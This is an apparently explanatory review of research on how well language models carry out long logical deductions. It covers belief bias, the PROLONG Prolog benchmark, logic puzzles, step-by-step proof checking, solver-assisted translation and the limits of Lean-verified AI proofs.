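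The pattern of mistakes can help to separate these explanations. If belief bias is the cause, a model should wrongly accept plausible conclusions and wrongly reject implausible ones. Qwen2.5-32B made both errors without a chain, but was at least 98% accurate wherever belief and logic agreed. Distraction, or wording that is equally ambiguous in every group, should lower accuracy in all four groups. Li, Zhang and colleagues also kept a question only if at least four of five people agreed on the answer to each version. To separate the effect of the constraint's meaning from the effect of adding text, they wrote a version with an irrelevant clause of the same length as the one that states the constraint.

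### Which effects written reasoning removes

The evidence that a chain of thought helps is strongest for syllogisms, where Bertolazzi and colleagues compared the same models with and without one. Small reasoning models can still have trouble. When Kartáč and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B, with reasoning, to judge the competition's syllogisms directly, it was right 84.2% of the time and had a content effect of 14.7 points. When it only translated the premises and a prover gave the verdict, accuracy was 95.8% and the content effect was 2.3 points. Both results come from the same syllogisms, so wrong labels can't explain most of the difference. Part of the 14.7-point effect may be a general tendency to favour one verdict, which the competition's measure also counts.

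Poddar and colleagues found little consistent benefit from telling models to think step by step. But their prompt also told the models to reply with exactly one word, so models without a separate reasoning section may have written no reasoning.

It is less clear whether reasoning helps with unstated constraints. Li, Krishnan and Padman report that four models did much worse in reasoning mode when the constraint was absent, answering at most 22% of those questions correctly. This may be a grading error. They used a language model as judge, and Li, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge told about the constraint marks nearly every correct answer to such questions as wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the four models, got 82% of constraint-absent questions right in a test with fixed options and no judge, although its reasoning settings may have been different.

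DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had the highest selectivity of the ten models. R1 is a reasoning model, but comparing different models can't isolate the effect of a chain of thought. That would require testing the same model with and without a chain of thought on both versions of each question, and scoring the answers without a judge that has been given the constraint.

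## What happens as deductions get longer

Alice's problem takes two inference steps. A model that applies the rules should also be able to solve a problem that takes twenty, because each step repeats the same operation on a new statement. A shortcut may fail on longer problems. For example, the cues that BERT learned from one sample of logic problems failed on deeper problems from another sample. Testing a model on deeper proofs is therefore a useful way to check whether it has learned an inference procedure.

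A model that follows a correct procedure but makes occasional errors will fail more often as deductions get longer, so a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the model relied on a shortcut. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all d steps right with probability p^d. With p = 0.99, that is 82% for 20 steps and 61% for 50. With p = 0.92, it is 19% for 20 steps and 2% for 50.

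*The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) compares this curve with the accuracy of five models on three kinds of task. The frontier models followed the curve on two of them, with p between 0.92 and 0.99. On the third, chains of social relations, every model's accuracy collapsed beyond five steps. The best model fell to 50% at about 4.7 steps. To produce that result, it would have to make a mistake at roughly one step in seven, which makes occasional slips a less convincing explanation.

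### How PROLONG builds its problems

Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, tested much longer deductions. Their benchmark, PROLONG, uses Prolog, a programming language in which a program consists of facts and rules. One of their examples has depth 4. Here it is with Prolog's signs for "if" and "and" replaced by words:

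- Rules: `p(X,Y)` if `q(Y,X)` and `s(X)`; `q(X,Y)` if `r(X)` and `t(Y)`; `t(X)` if `u(X)`; `u(X)` if `v(X)`.
- Facts: `r(o1).` `r(o2).` `s(o1).` `v(o1).`
- Query: `p(o1,o2)`

Capital letters stand for any object. Prolog works backwards from the query:

1. p(o1,o2) requires q(o2,o1) and s(o1). The second is a fact.
2. q(o2,o1) requires r(o2) and t(o1). The first is a fact.
3. t(o1) requires u(o1).
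4. u(o1) requires v(o1), which is a fact, so the query is provable.

The symbols have no meaning outside the program, so belief bias can't affect the answer.

The generator starts from a query and writes a rule for it, usually with two or more conditions. It then writes a rule for each condition, and so on, until every path ends in a fact. At least one path has the full depth, while the others have random lengths. Each property or relation has only one rule, so a solver never has to choose between rules. To create an unprovable query, the generator copies the facts for different objects and alters one, which breaks a single link in the proof. It then shuffles everything.

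Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 100 programs for each even depth from 0 to 22. Each program has one provable and one unprovable query, so a model can't tell the two apart by the number of rules, a cue BERT used.

A model must establish every condition of every rule, although Al-Negheimish and colleagues describe the proofs as simple chains. The proofs therefore require much more work than their depth suggests, as these median figures show.

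| Depth | Statements in a full proof | Length of the program in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 351 |
| 10 | 229 | 2,543 |
| 16 | 1,557 | 17,059 |
| 20 | 4,255 | 45,870 |
| 22 | 5,604 | 62,071 |

A model that checked every statement at depth 20 would need about 99.98% accuracy on each one to complete half of its proofs without a mistake.

### Accuracy by depth

The eight models tested were reasoning models released between February and April 2026. All were close to perfect on the shallowest problems. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.4-mini and three Qwen models declined at somewhat different rates, but all six did no better than chance beyond depth 10. Claude Opus 4.7 was about as accurate as GPT-5.5 until depth 12, fell sharply between depths 14 and 16, and was near chance at depth 22. GPT-5.5 remained accurate until depth 16 and scored 67% at depth 20. Guessing gives 50%, so a model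 could reach 67% by solving about a third of the problems and guessing the rest.

These results are hard to explain by a crude shortcut. GPT-5.5 was still accurate on proofs with more than a thousand statements, even though the names were meaningless and the same program accompanied both answers. But Al-Negheimish and colleagues are right that no model showed a procedure that works at any depth. Neither did the models trained on ScaleLogic.

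### The drift towards "unprovable"

Half of the queries at each depth are provable, but beyond depth 10, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 increasingly answered "unprovable". By depths 16 to 18, they gave that answer to the great majority of queries. GPT-5.5 did the same to a lesser extent. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "unprovable" to 97 of the 100 provable queries and 91 of the 100 unprovable ones, so its accuracy was at most 47%.

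The two Qwen3.5 models failed in another way. They often ran out of tokens before answering, even at depth 10.

Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that models stop working through a proof when it becomes too long and default to "no". Ordinary mistakes could also produce this drift toward "no". A query is provable only if every condition holds, so a model that overlooks a single fact among thousands will conclude that the query is unprovable. To wrongly conclude that a query is provable, it has to miss the one condition that fails. The more facts a model has to look up, the more often such oversights will lead it to answer "no", even if it never stops early.

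### Separating depth from length

Deeper problems in PROLONG are also longer (the correlation is 0.97), so Al-Negheimish and colleagues generated 50 new programs of depth 10 and asked about statements at different depths within each. In the example above, p(o1,o2) has depth 4 and t(o1) has depth 2, but the model reads the same program in both cases. The table shows the average accuracy of four open models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the three Qwen models).

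| Depth of the query | Original programs: length in tokens | Original programs: accuracy | Shared programs (2,604 tokens): accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 68.3% |

Accuracy fell by 17 points between depth 0 and depth 10 when program length was held fixed. At depth 0, accuracy was 14 points lower on a longer program. The estimated effects of depth and length were also comparable in a statistical model.

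Answering a query of depth 0 only requires checking whether a statement is on the list of facts, so 85.5% accuracy is surprisingly low for a program of about 2,600 tokens. Some of the failures may be unfinished answers, because the Qwen3.5 models tend to run out of tokens. The experiment also stops at depth 10 and leaves out GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, whose accuracy fell only beyond that depth.

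### The reasons given for "unprovable"

A correct answer of "unprovable" should be based on the fact that is actually missing. Al-Negheimish and colleagues checked this at depth 22, using GPT-5.5 to analyse the reasoning. GPT-5.5 had correctly answered "unprovable" 84 times.

| Reason given by GPT-5.5 | Answers |
|---|---|
| Named the fact that was missing | 34 |
| Named something else, although it was provable | 21 |
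| Gave a vague or incomplete proof | 15 |
| Gave no reasoning | 14 |

So at least a quarter of these correct answers came with a wrong reason. The 29 answers with vague or no reasoning are uninformative, because OpenAI releases only summaries of GPT-5.5's reasoning, and a summary may leave out the decisive step. When GPT-5.5 wrongly answered "unprovable", its summary typically contained a correct start to the proof, then a false claim that a fact was missing from the program. This fits the explanation that GPT-5.5 overlooked facts.

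DeepSeek-V4-Pro's full reasoning is available, and it mentioned the missing fact in only 11% of the model's 91 correct "unprovable" answers. The model also rejected almost every provable query, so nearly all of its correct answers at this depth seem to result from a tendency to say "no".

Al-Negheimish and colleagues call such reasoning unfaithful because it departs from the correct derivation. It doesn't logically support the answer, but it may still accurately reflect the model's mistake. For example, the model may write that a fact is missing because it overlooked that fact.

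### Token limits and tools

Most of the models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and the Qwen models up to 82,000. Al-Negheimish and colleagues acknowledge that higher limits might improve accuracy. But GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.4-mini averaged fewer than 20,000 tokens at every depth. At depth 22, that is fewer than four tokens per statement in the proof, too few to write the proof out. These models stopped or skipped steps long before reaching the limit. PROLONG therefore tests both whether a model can carry out a very long deduction and whether it will.

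The models also had no tools. An ordinary Prolog interpreter solves even the largest problems in about half a second, so a model that could run code might only have to pass the program to the interpreter.

### ZebraLogic

In a logic grid puzzle, the solver works out who lives in which house and what each person drinks or does for a hobby. One puzzle in *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025) has three houses. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker, who isn't in the second house, so the milk drinker must be in the third house and the cook in the second.

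With N houses and M attributes, there are (N!)^M possible arrangements, or 216 for three houses and three attributes. Larger puzzles often require the solver to try an assumption and go back if it leads to a contradiction, so they test search as well as the ability to make long deductions. Lin and colleagues generated 1,000 puzzles, each with exactly one solution, and grouped them by the number of possible arrangements.

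| Model | Under 1,000 | 1,000 to 1 million | 1 million to 10 billion | 10 billion or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2% | 92.1% | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4% | 95.7% | 73.5% | 28.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7% | 28.9% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.3% | 22.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

Lin and colleagues called this decline the "curse of complexity" and suspected that the models' reasoning had inherent limits. Using larger models helped mainly on small puzzles. Long reasoning helped much more, as the gap between the upper and lower halves of the table shows. An early version of o1 wrote about 400 hidden reasoning tokens for each contradiction an ordinary solver hit on the same puzzle, but its reasoning stopped getting longer on the hardest puzzles.

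### The Illusion of Thinking

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument using four puzzles of adjustable size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of n disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

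The Apple researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. On easy puzzles, models without reasoning training did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on the hardest. As the puzzles neared the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models began to write less, although most were well below their limit of 64,000 tokens. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi hardly changed the difficulty at which they failed.

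Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objects that the experiment measured output limits instead of reasoning. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for 13 disks would take more than 64,000 tokens. But most models failed before nine disks, when the list needs only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen accepts this and argues that models choose to stop early, citing one that announced it would cut its answer short. Stopping early can't explain all the failures, because Shojaee and colleagues checked each move with a simulator and found wrong ones well before the end. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 50.

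Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Accuracy was very high, but there were too few trials for a firm estimate. The program is a standard textbook example, so a model could have recalled it. The high accuracy, together with the failure to follow a supplied algorithm, suggests that the models knew the procedure but couldn't carry it out reliably for hundreds of moves. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would complete all 255 moves only 8% of the time.

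Shojaee and colleagues offer two reasons to doubt that occasional slips fully explain the collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10, whereas a constant error rate would put the first mistake at about the same point in both. DeepSeek-R1 also still collapsed when it picked tokens without randomness. This second result is weaker evidence, since a model can make mistakes even when it always picks its most likely token.

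### The unsolvable puzzles

In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so models had been marked as failing on unsolvable cases. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition. A boat for k people can take at most 2k − 1 pairs across when k is three or less, and any number of pairs when k is four or more. The study repeated the experiment using only solvable cases.

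This is a serious error in the original test, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, and made its first mistake as early as move 4. The same model solved the 31-move Tower of Hanoi almost every time.

Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare in training data. Lawsen argues that length is a poor measure of difficulty, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, while other puzzles require search. Both explanations fit the results, and under either one, the number of steps can't be used to compare difficulty across puzzles.

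### How quickly these failures date

Later models solve nearly all of ZebraLogic. On 200 of its puzzles, *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 99.5% for GLM-5.3 and 98.5% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. These scores show that the "curse of complexity" was not a fixed limit at these puzzle sizes. However, developers may have trained the models on similar puzzles, so the models may not do as well on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

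Results on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of puzzles that need long deductions, changed even faster. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (Davis, Haller and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models without tools in April and October 2026.

| Date | Model | Puzzles | Solved | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek V4-Pro, GPT-5.4 | 200 each | 0% | – |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 50 | 54% | 50,794 |
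| October | GPT-6 Astra | 50 | 68% | 28,336 |
| October | GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 44% | 18,797 |

Many of the October failures came from token limits or provider errors, not mistakes in deduction. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the 100,000-token limit on 14 of the 23 puzzles it failed to solve, and provider errors ended 6 of GPT-6 Astra's attempts and 11 of GPT-6.1 Sol's. The results predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so the strongest current models may do better.

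The contrast may somewhat overstate how much models improved in six months. The April models also solved none of 200 puzzles from a Sudoku variant played on hexagons, even though some had extra clues. The October models solved 96 to 100% of a harder version. The April models' scores of zero on both kinds of puzzle could partly reflect how the researchers ran those models.

Davis and colleagues also trained a small language model to write the solved grid without reasoning first. It solved nearly every puzzle with one or two blank cells, but none of 256 normal Sudoku-Extreme puzzles. Their own model, with only 800,000 parameters, solved 99.999% of the full test set. It repeatedly narrows down the possibilities, guesses a digit when it can't yet finish, and restarts from the original puzzle if it detects a contradiction.

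The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* by Song, Han and Goodman (2026) lists many other weaknesses. Models trained on "A is B" often failed to infer "B is A", and some could recall two facts separately but not combine them. Others miscounted, or made more arithmetic mistakes as numbers grew longer. Much of this evidence comes from models released in 2024 or earlier, so each weakness needs retesting before anyone attributes it to current models.

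Researchers can still write logic problems that current models fail. *HyperLogic* includes 100 Chinese problems with far more possibilities than a model can list in its reasoning. No model scored above 16% without tools. When models could run code and use a library for logic problems, the best, Claude Opus 5, reached 57%.

On an easier set from the same study, models lost track of the possibilities much more often than they misread the rules, and most missed valid cases far more often than they added invalid ones. Claude Opus 5 also stopped early on many of the problems it got wrong. On the hardest third of that set, its reasoning had a median length of 73,400 tokens when its answer was right and 9,500 when it was wrong. This resembles the shrinking effort that Shojaee and colleagues found, but GLM-5.3 wrote slightly more when it was wrong.

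## Checking written steps against a formal proof

GPT-5.5 gave some correct answers on PROLONG while making false claims about which fact was missing. A test score doesn't show these errors, so researchers translate each written step into formal logic and check whether it follows.

### PrOntoQA

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, designed the PrOntoQA problems to make this translation easy. A program creates a small hierarchy of categories, builds a proof from it, and turns both into simple English sentences. Another program can then turn a model's sentences back into logic. The main problems use invented categories, such as "wumpus", so that a model can't answer from memory. Here is a shortened example with real ones:

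- Facts and rules: Fae is a cat. Cats are carnivores. Carnivores are not herbivorous. Carnivores are mammals.
- Query: True or false: Fae is not herbivorous.

The proof applies one rule of inference twice: if all cats are carnivores and Fae is a cat, then Fae is a carnivore. Saparov and He classify each step by whether it follows, whether it skips anything, and whether it leads towards the query.

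| Step | Class |
|---|---|
| "Fae is a carnivore", from "Fae is a cat" and "Cats are carnivores" | Valid and useful |
| "Fae is not herbivorous", straight from "Fae is a cat" | Valid, but skips a step |
| "Cats are not herbivorous", by combining two rules | Valid, but needs a further rule of inference |
| "Fae is a mammal", from "Fae is a carnivore" | Valid but misleading, because it doesn't help to answer the query |
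| "Every carnivore is a cat" | Invalid |

The tests covered GPT-3 and InstructGPT models from 2022, on proofs of one, three and five steps. Only the largest model did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented categories, about 93% of its steps were valid and 6% invalid. Its proofs most often first went wrong at a valid but misleading step. When several rules applied, the model sometimes chose one that led away from the query, and the longer it stayed off the correct path, the less likely it was to return.

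With real categories and true rules, the model did much better, and its accuracy didn't fall when the number of steps rose from three to five. Saparov and He think the model used what it had learned in training to skip steps.

### Correct answers from invalid reasoning

Saparov and He also compared answer accuracy with proof accuracy. They counted a proof as correct if an unbroken path of steps led from the premises to the conclusion, even if it contained invalid steps elsewhere. When they allowed skipped steps and the extra rule of inference, the two accuracies rose and fell together across 48 experiments. They concluded that answer accuracy is a good measure of reasoning.

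Mondorf and Plank (2024), in *Comparing Inferential Strategies of Humans and Large Language Models in Deductive Reasoning*, found that models often reached correct answers without sound reasoning. They gave five open models 12 problems about coloured marbles, five times each, and two trained annotators graded all 300 responses by hand. LLaMA-2-70B gave the right answer 56.7% of the time but reasoned soundly only 31.7% of the time. LLaMA-2-7B was right 46.7% of the time but never reasoned soundly. Across all responses, correct answers and sound reasoning were only moderately correlated (0.45).

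One problem has these premises:

- There is a pink marble if and only if there is an olive one.
- If there is an olive marble, there is a brown one.
- There is either a brown marble or a black one, but not both.

The proposed conclusion is that there is either a pink marble or a black one, but not both. LLaMA-2-70B accepted this conclusion after showing only that a pink marble rules out a black one. But a box with only a brown marble satisfies every premise and contains neither pink nor black. The models often checked only one case in this way. They also overlooked negations, or inferred "if not A then not B" from "if A then B".

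The two studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Saparov and He compared averages over hundreds of problems, which can rise and fall together even if many individual answers are lucky. Mondorf and Plank compared individual responses, and their models did about as well as guessing on true-or-false questions, so many correct answers were bound to lack a sound argument. Their result shows that a correct answer can accompany bad reasoning, but the rates they found apply to weak models from 2023.

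In *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, Sieker and Zarrieß (2026) gave the marble problems to newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but asked for answers without reasoning. Other studies checked newer models' full chains on different tasks. Wang and colleagues, who checked ScaleLogic responses, and Arcuschin and colleagues, who reviewed Putnam solutions, both still found some correct answers with unsupported reasoning.

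### Letting a solver derive the answer

A language model can also translate a problem into logic and leave the deduction to a solver, an ordinary program for logical problems. For Alice's problem, the solver would add "Alice is not sad" to the facts and rules and check whether they can all be true together. They can't, so it follows that Alice is sad.

In such a system, the formal derivation produces the answer by design, so no experiment is needed to show that the answer depends on it. The remaining risk is that the model mistranslates the problem and the solver correctly solves a different one.

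Several entries to the SemEval syllogism competition worked this way, including the one by Kartáč and colleagues. When their small model judged its own formulas instead of passing them to the prover, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 79.2%, below the 84.2% it achieved on the original English. The model was evidently much better at translation than at deduction. It also had a high content effect of 20.2 points when judging the formulas, perhaps because they still contained recognisable words.

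All of the prover system's clear errors came from translation. In one, the conclusion to be proved was that some electronic devices are not computers. The model wrote "not computers" as a new category, `noncomputer`, instead of negating `computer`. The prover treats `noncomputer` and `computer` as unrelated symbols, so it could not complete the proof.

Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026), in *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, found that translation errors mostly push the verdict toward "invalid". When a language model extracted the logical structure and the solver Z3 checked validity, the system was right on 97.6% of invalid syllogisms but only 52.2% of valid ones. Most translation errors break the exact connection between terms that makes an argument valid, but they rarely create such a connection in an invalid argument.

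For example, "There are no humans that are not made of glass" means that all humans are made of glass, but the model recorded it as "No humans are made of glass". In another case, it treated "the class of birds" as a different category from "birds".

Z3 alone had a content effect of 26.3 points by the competition's measure, and most of that also comes from this gap between valid and invalid arguments. Among arguments of the same validity, believability changed Z3's accuracy by at most 3.4 points.

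Akinfaderin and Diallo got better results by using Z3 only when five language-model classifiers split three to two. Accuracy rose from 93.4% to 94.3%. Z3 overruled the majority 30 times and was correct in 19 of those cases. In the other 11, it rejected a valid syllogism.

Translating an invalid argument into formal logic can also make it look valid. Muhamad and colleagues found such errors when their system handled non-English arguments without first translating them into English, because it sometimes treated an irrelevant premise as part of the argument.

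### What Lean certifies

A solver such as Z3 searches for an answer itself. Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can check a proof that a person or a model supplies. Alice's problem could look like this in Lean:

```
theorem alice (smart cautious evil sad : Prop)
    (f1 : smart) (f2 : cautious)
    (r1 : smart → evil) (r2 : evil ∧ cautious → sad) :
    sad := r2 ⟨r1 f1, f2⟩
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement that, given two facts and two rules, Alice is sad. The proof, which follows `:=`, applies the first rule to the fact that she is smart, combines the result with the fact that she is cautious, and applies the second rule. Without `f2`, the proof would fail.

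A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the finished proof. According to Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Lean's reliability does not depend on the tools that helped construct the proof, and separate programs can check the proof again. The kernel would accept the proof above whether a model had worked it out, memorised it or found it by trying random combinations.

Kernels can have bugs. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture exploited one, which the developers fixed within an hour of receiving the bug report (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Lean now comes with four additional kernels, including one with its own proof of consistency, according to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026). *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how mathematicians used that kernel to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann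 hypothesis in November.

A correct proof may also prove something other than the intended theorem. If the second rule in the example were `evil → sad`, Lean would accept a shorter proof, but that proof would solve a different problem. Xena's mathematics blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a subtler example, in which Fermat's Last Theorem is stated as aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers with n at least 3. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all 0. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it.

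Xena also examined the mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader might easily assume that Lean had checked the main result. Comparator, a tool on Lean Reservoir, helps prevent this confusion. It checks a submitted proof against a statement fixed in advance and a list of permitted axioms, but someone still has to confirm that the statement is the right one.

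### Checked proofs and written arguments

An AI result may come with a paper and a Lean proof, as well as the reasoning the model wrote while searching. Lean checks only the Lean proof. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations does not correspond to the argument in OpenAI's paper. If so, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem it states, but it gives no assurance that the paper's argument is correct.

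They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't establish how often translations of real papers go wrong.

Checking a proof may reveal little about its origin, as the disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture shows. The conjecture concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A polytope's diameter is the number of edges on the shortest route between its two most distant corners. For a cube, it is 3. The conjecture was that a single polynomial in the numbers of dimensions and sides limits the diameter of every polytope (Kalai, 2026, *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*).

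In November 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The model found polytopes whose diameters grow faster than any polynomial. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that the proof has passed Lean. OpenAI has not disclosed what it asked the model to do or how much researchers guided it. Outsiders can therefore be confident that the conclusion follows, but they don't know what led the model to the proof.

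The published text may also differ from what the model wrote. For another group of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the system with the mathematical arguments but says staff helped write the papers and put the proofs into Lean.

The formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups started from a human proof instead. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetries. The classification states that every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how company staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced a complete Lean proof of 43.1 million lines in 24 days.

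The work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) notes that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports that the Lean version proves it with a different argument. Mathematicians had thus relied on a correct conclusion with a faulty argument, much like a model that answers Alice's problem correctly after an invalid step.

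The statement of the classification depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the exceptional groups, and considers the successful proof the best evidence that those definitions are right. This is reasonable, because a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

Both proofs establish logical support, regardless of how the models found them. Neither shows that a model's informal chain of thought led to the result, because an agent can try many approaches and keep whatever passes the checker. Testing for causal support would require an intervention, such as changing an agent's written plan and seeing whether the agent still finds the same proof.

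### Long proofs and long deductions

AI systems can prove major theorems, yet reasoning models fail on PROLONG, where every step is simple. One difference is that the PROLONG models had no tools to catch their mistakes. At 99% accuracy per step, a model completes a 1,000-step deduction without a mistake only about 0.004% of the time. If a checker rejects each wrong step and the model retries until it gets that step right, the model needs only about 1,010 attempts at single steps to finish.

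This calculation leaves out the problem Saparov and He identified. A checker rejects invalid steps but accepts valid ones that lead nowhere, so the agents also had to find useful steps. PROLONG never requires a choice between rules, so accuracy matters most there. The mathematical results are therefore strong evidence that AI systems can find long proofs with a checker's help, while PROLONG provides equally good evidence that the models tested could not reliably carry out long deductions on their own.

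The systems also differed, since OpenAI used an unreleased model for the Hirsch disproof and PROLONG tested public models from early 2026. *HyperLogic* offers a closer comparison because it reports scores on the same difficult problems with and without tools, and the best score was much higher with tools.
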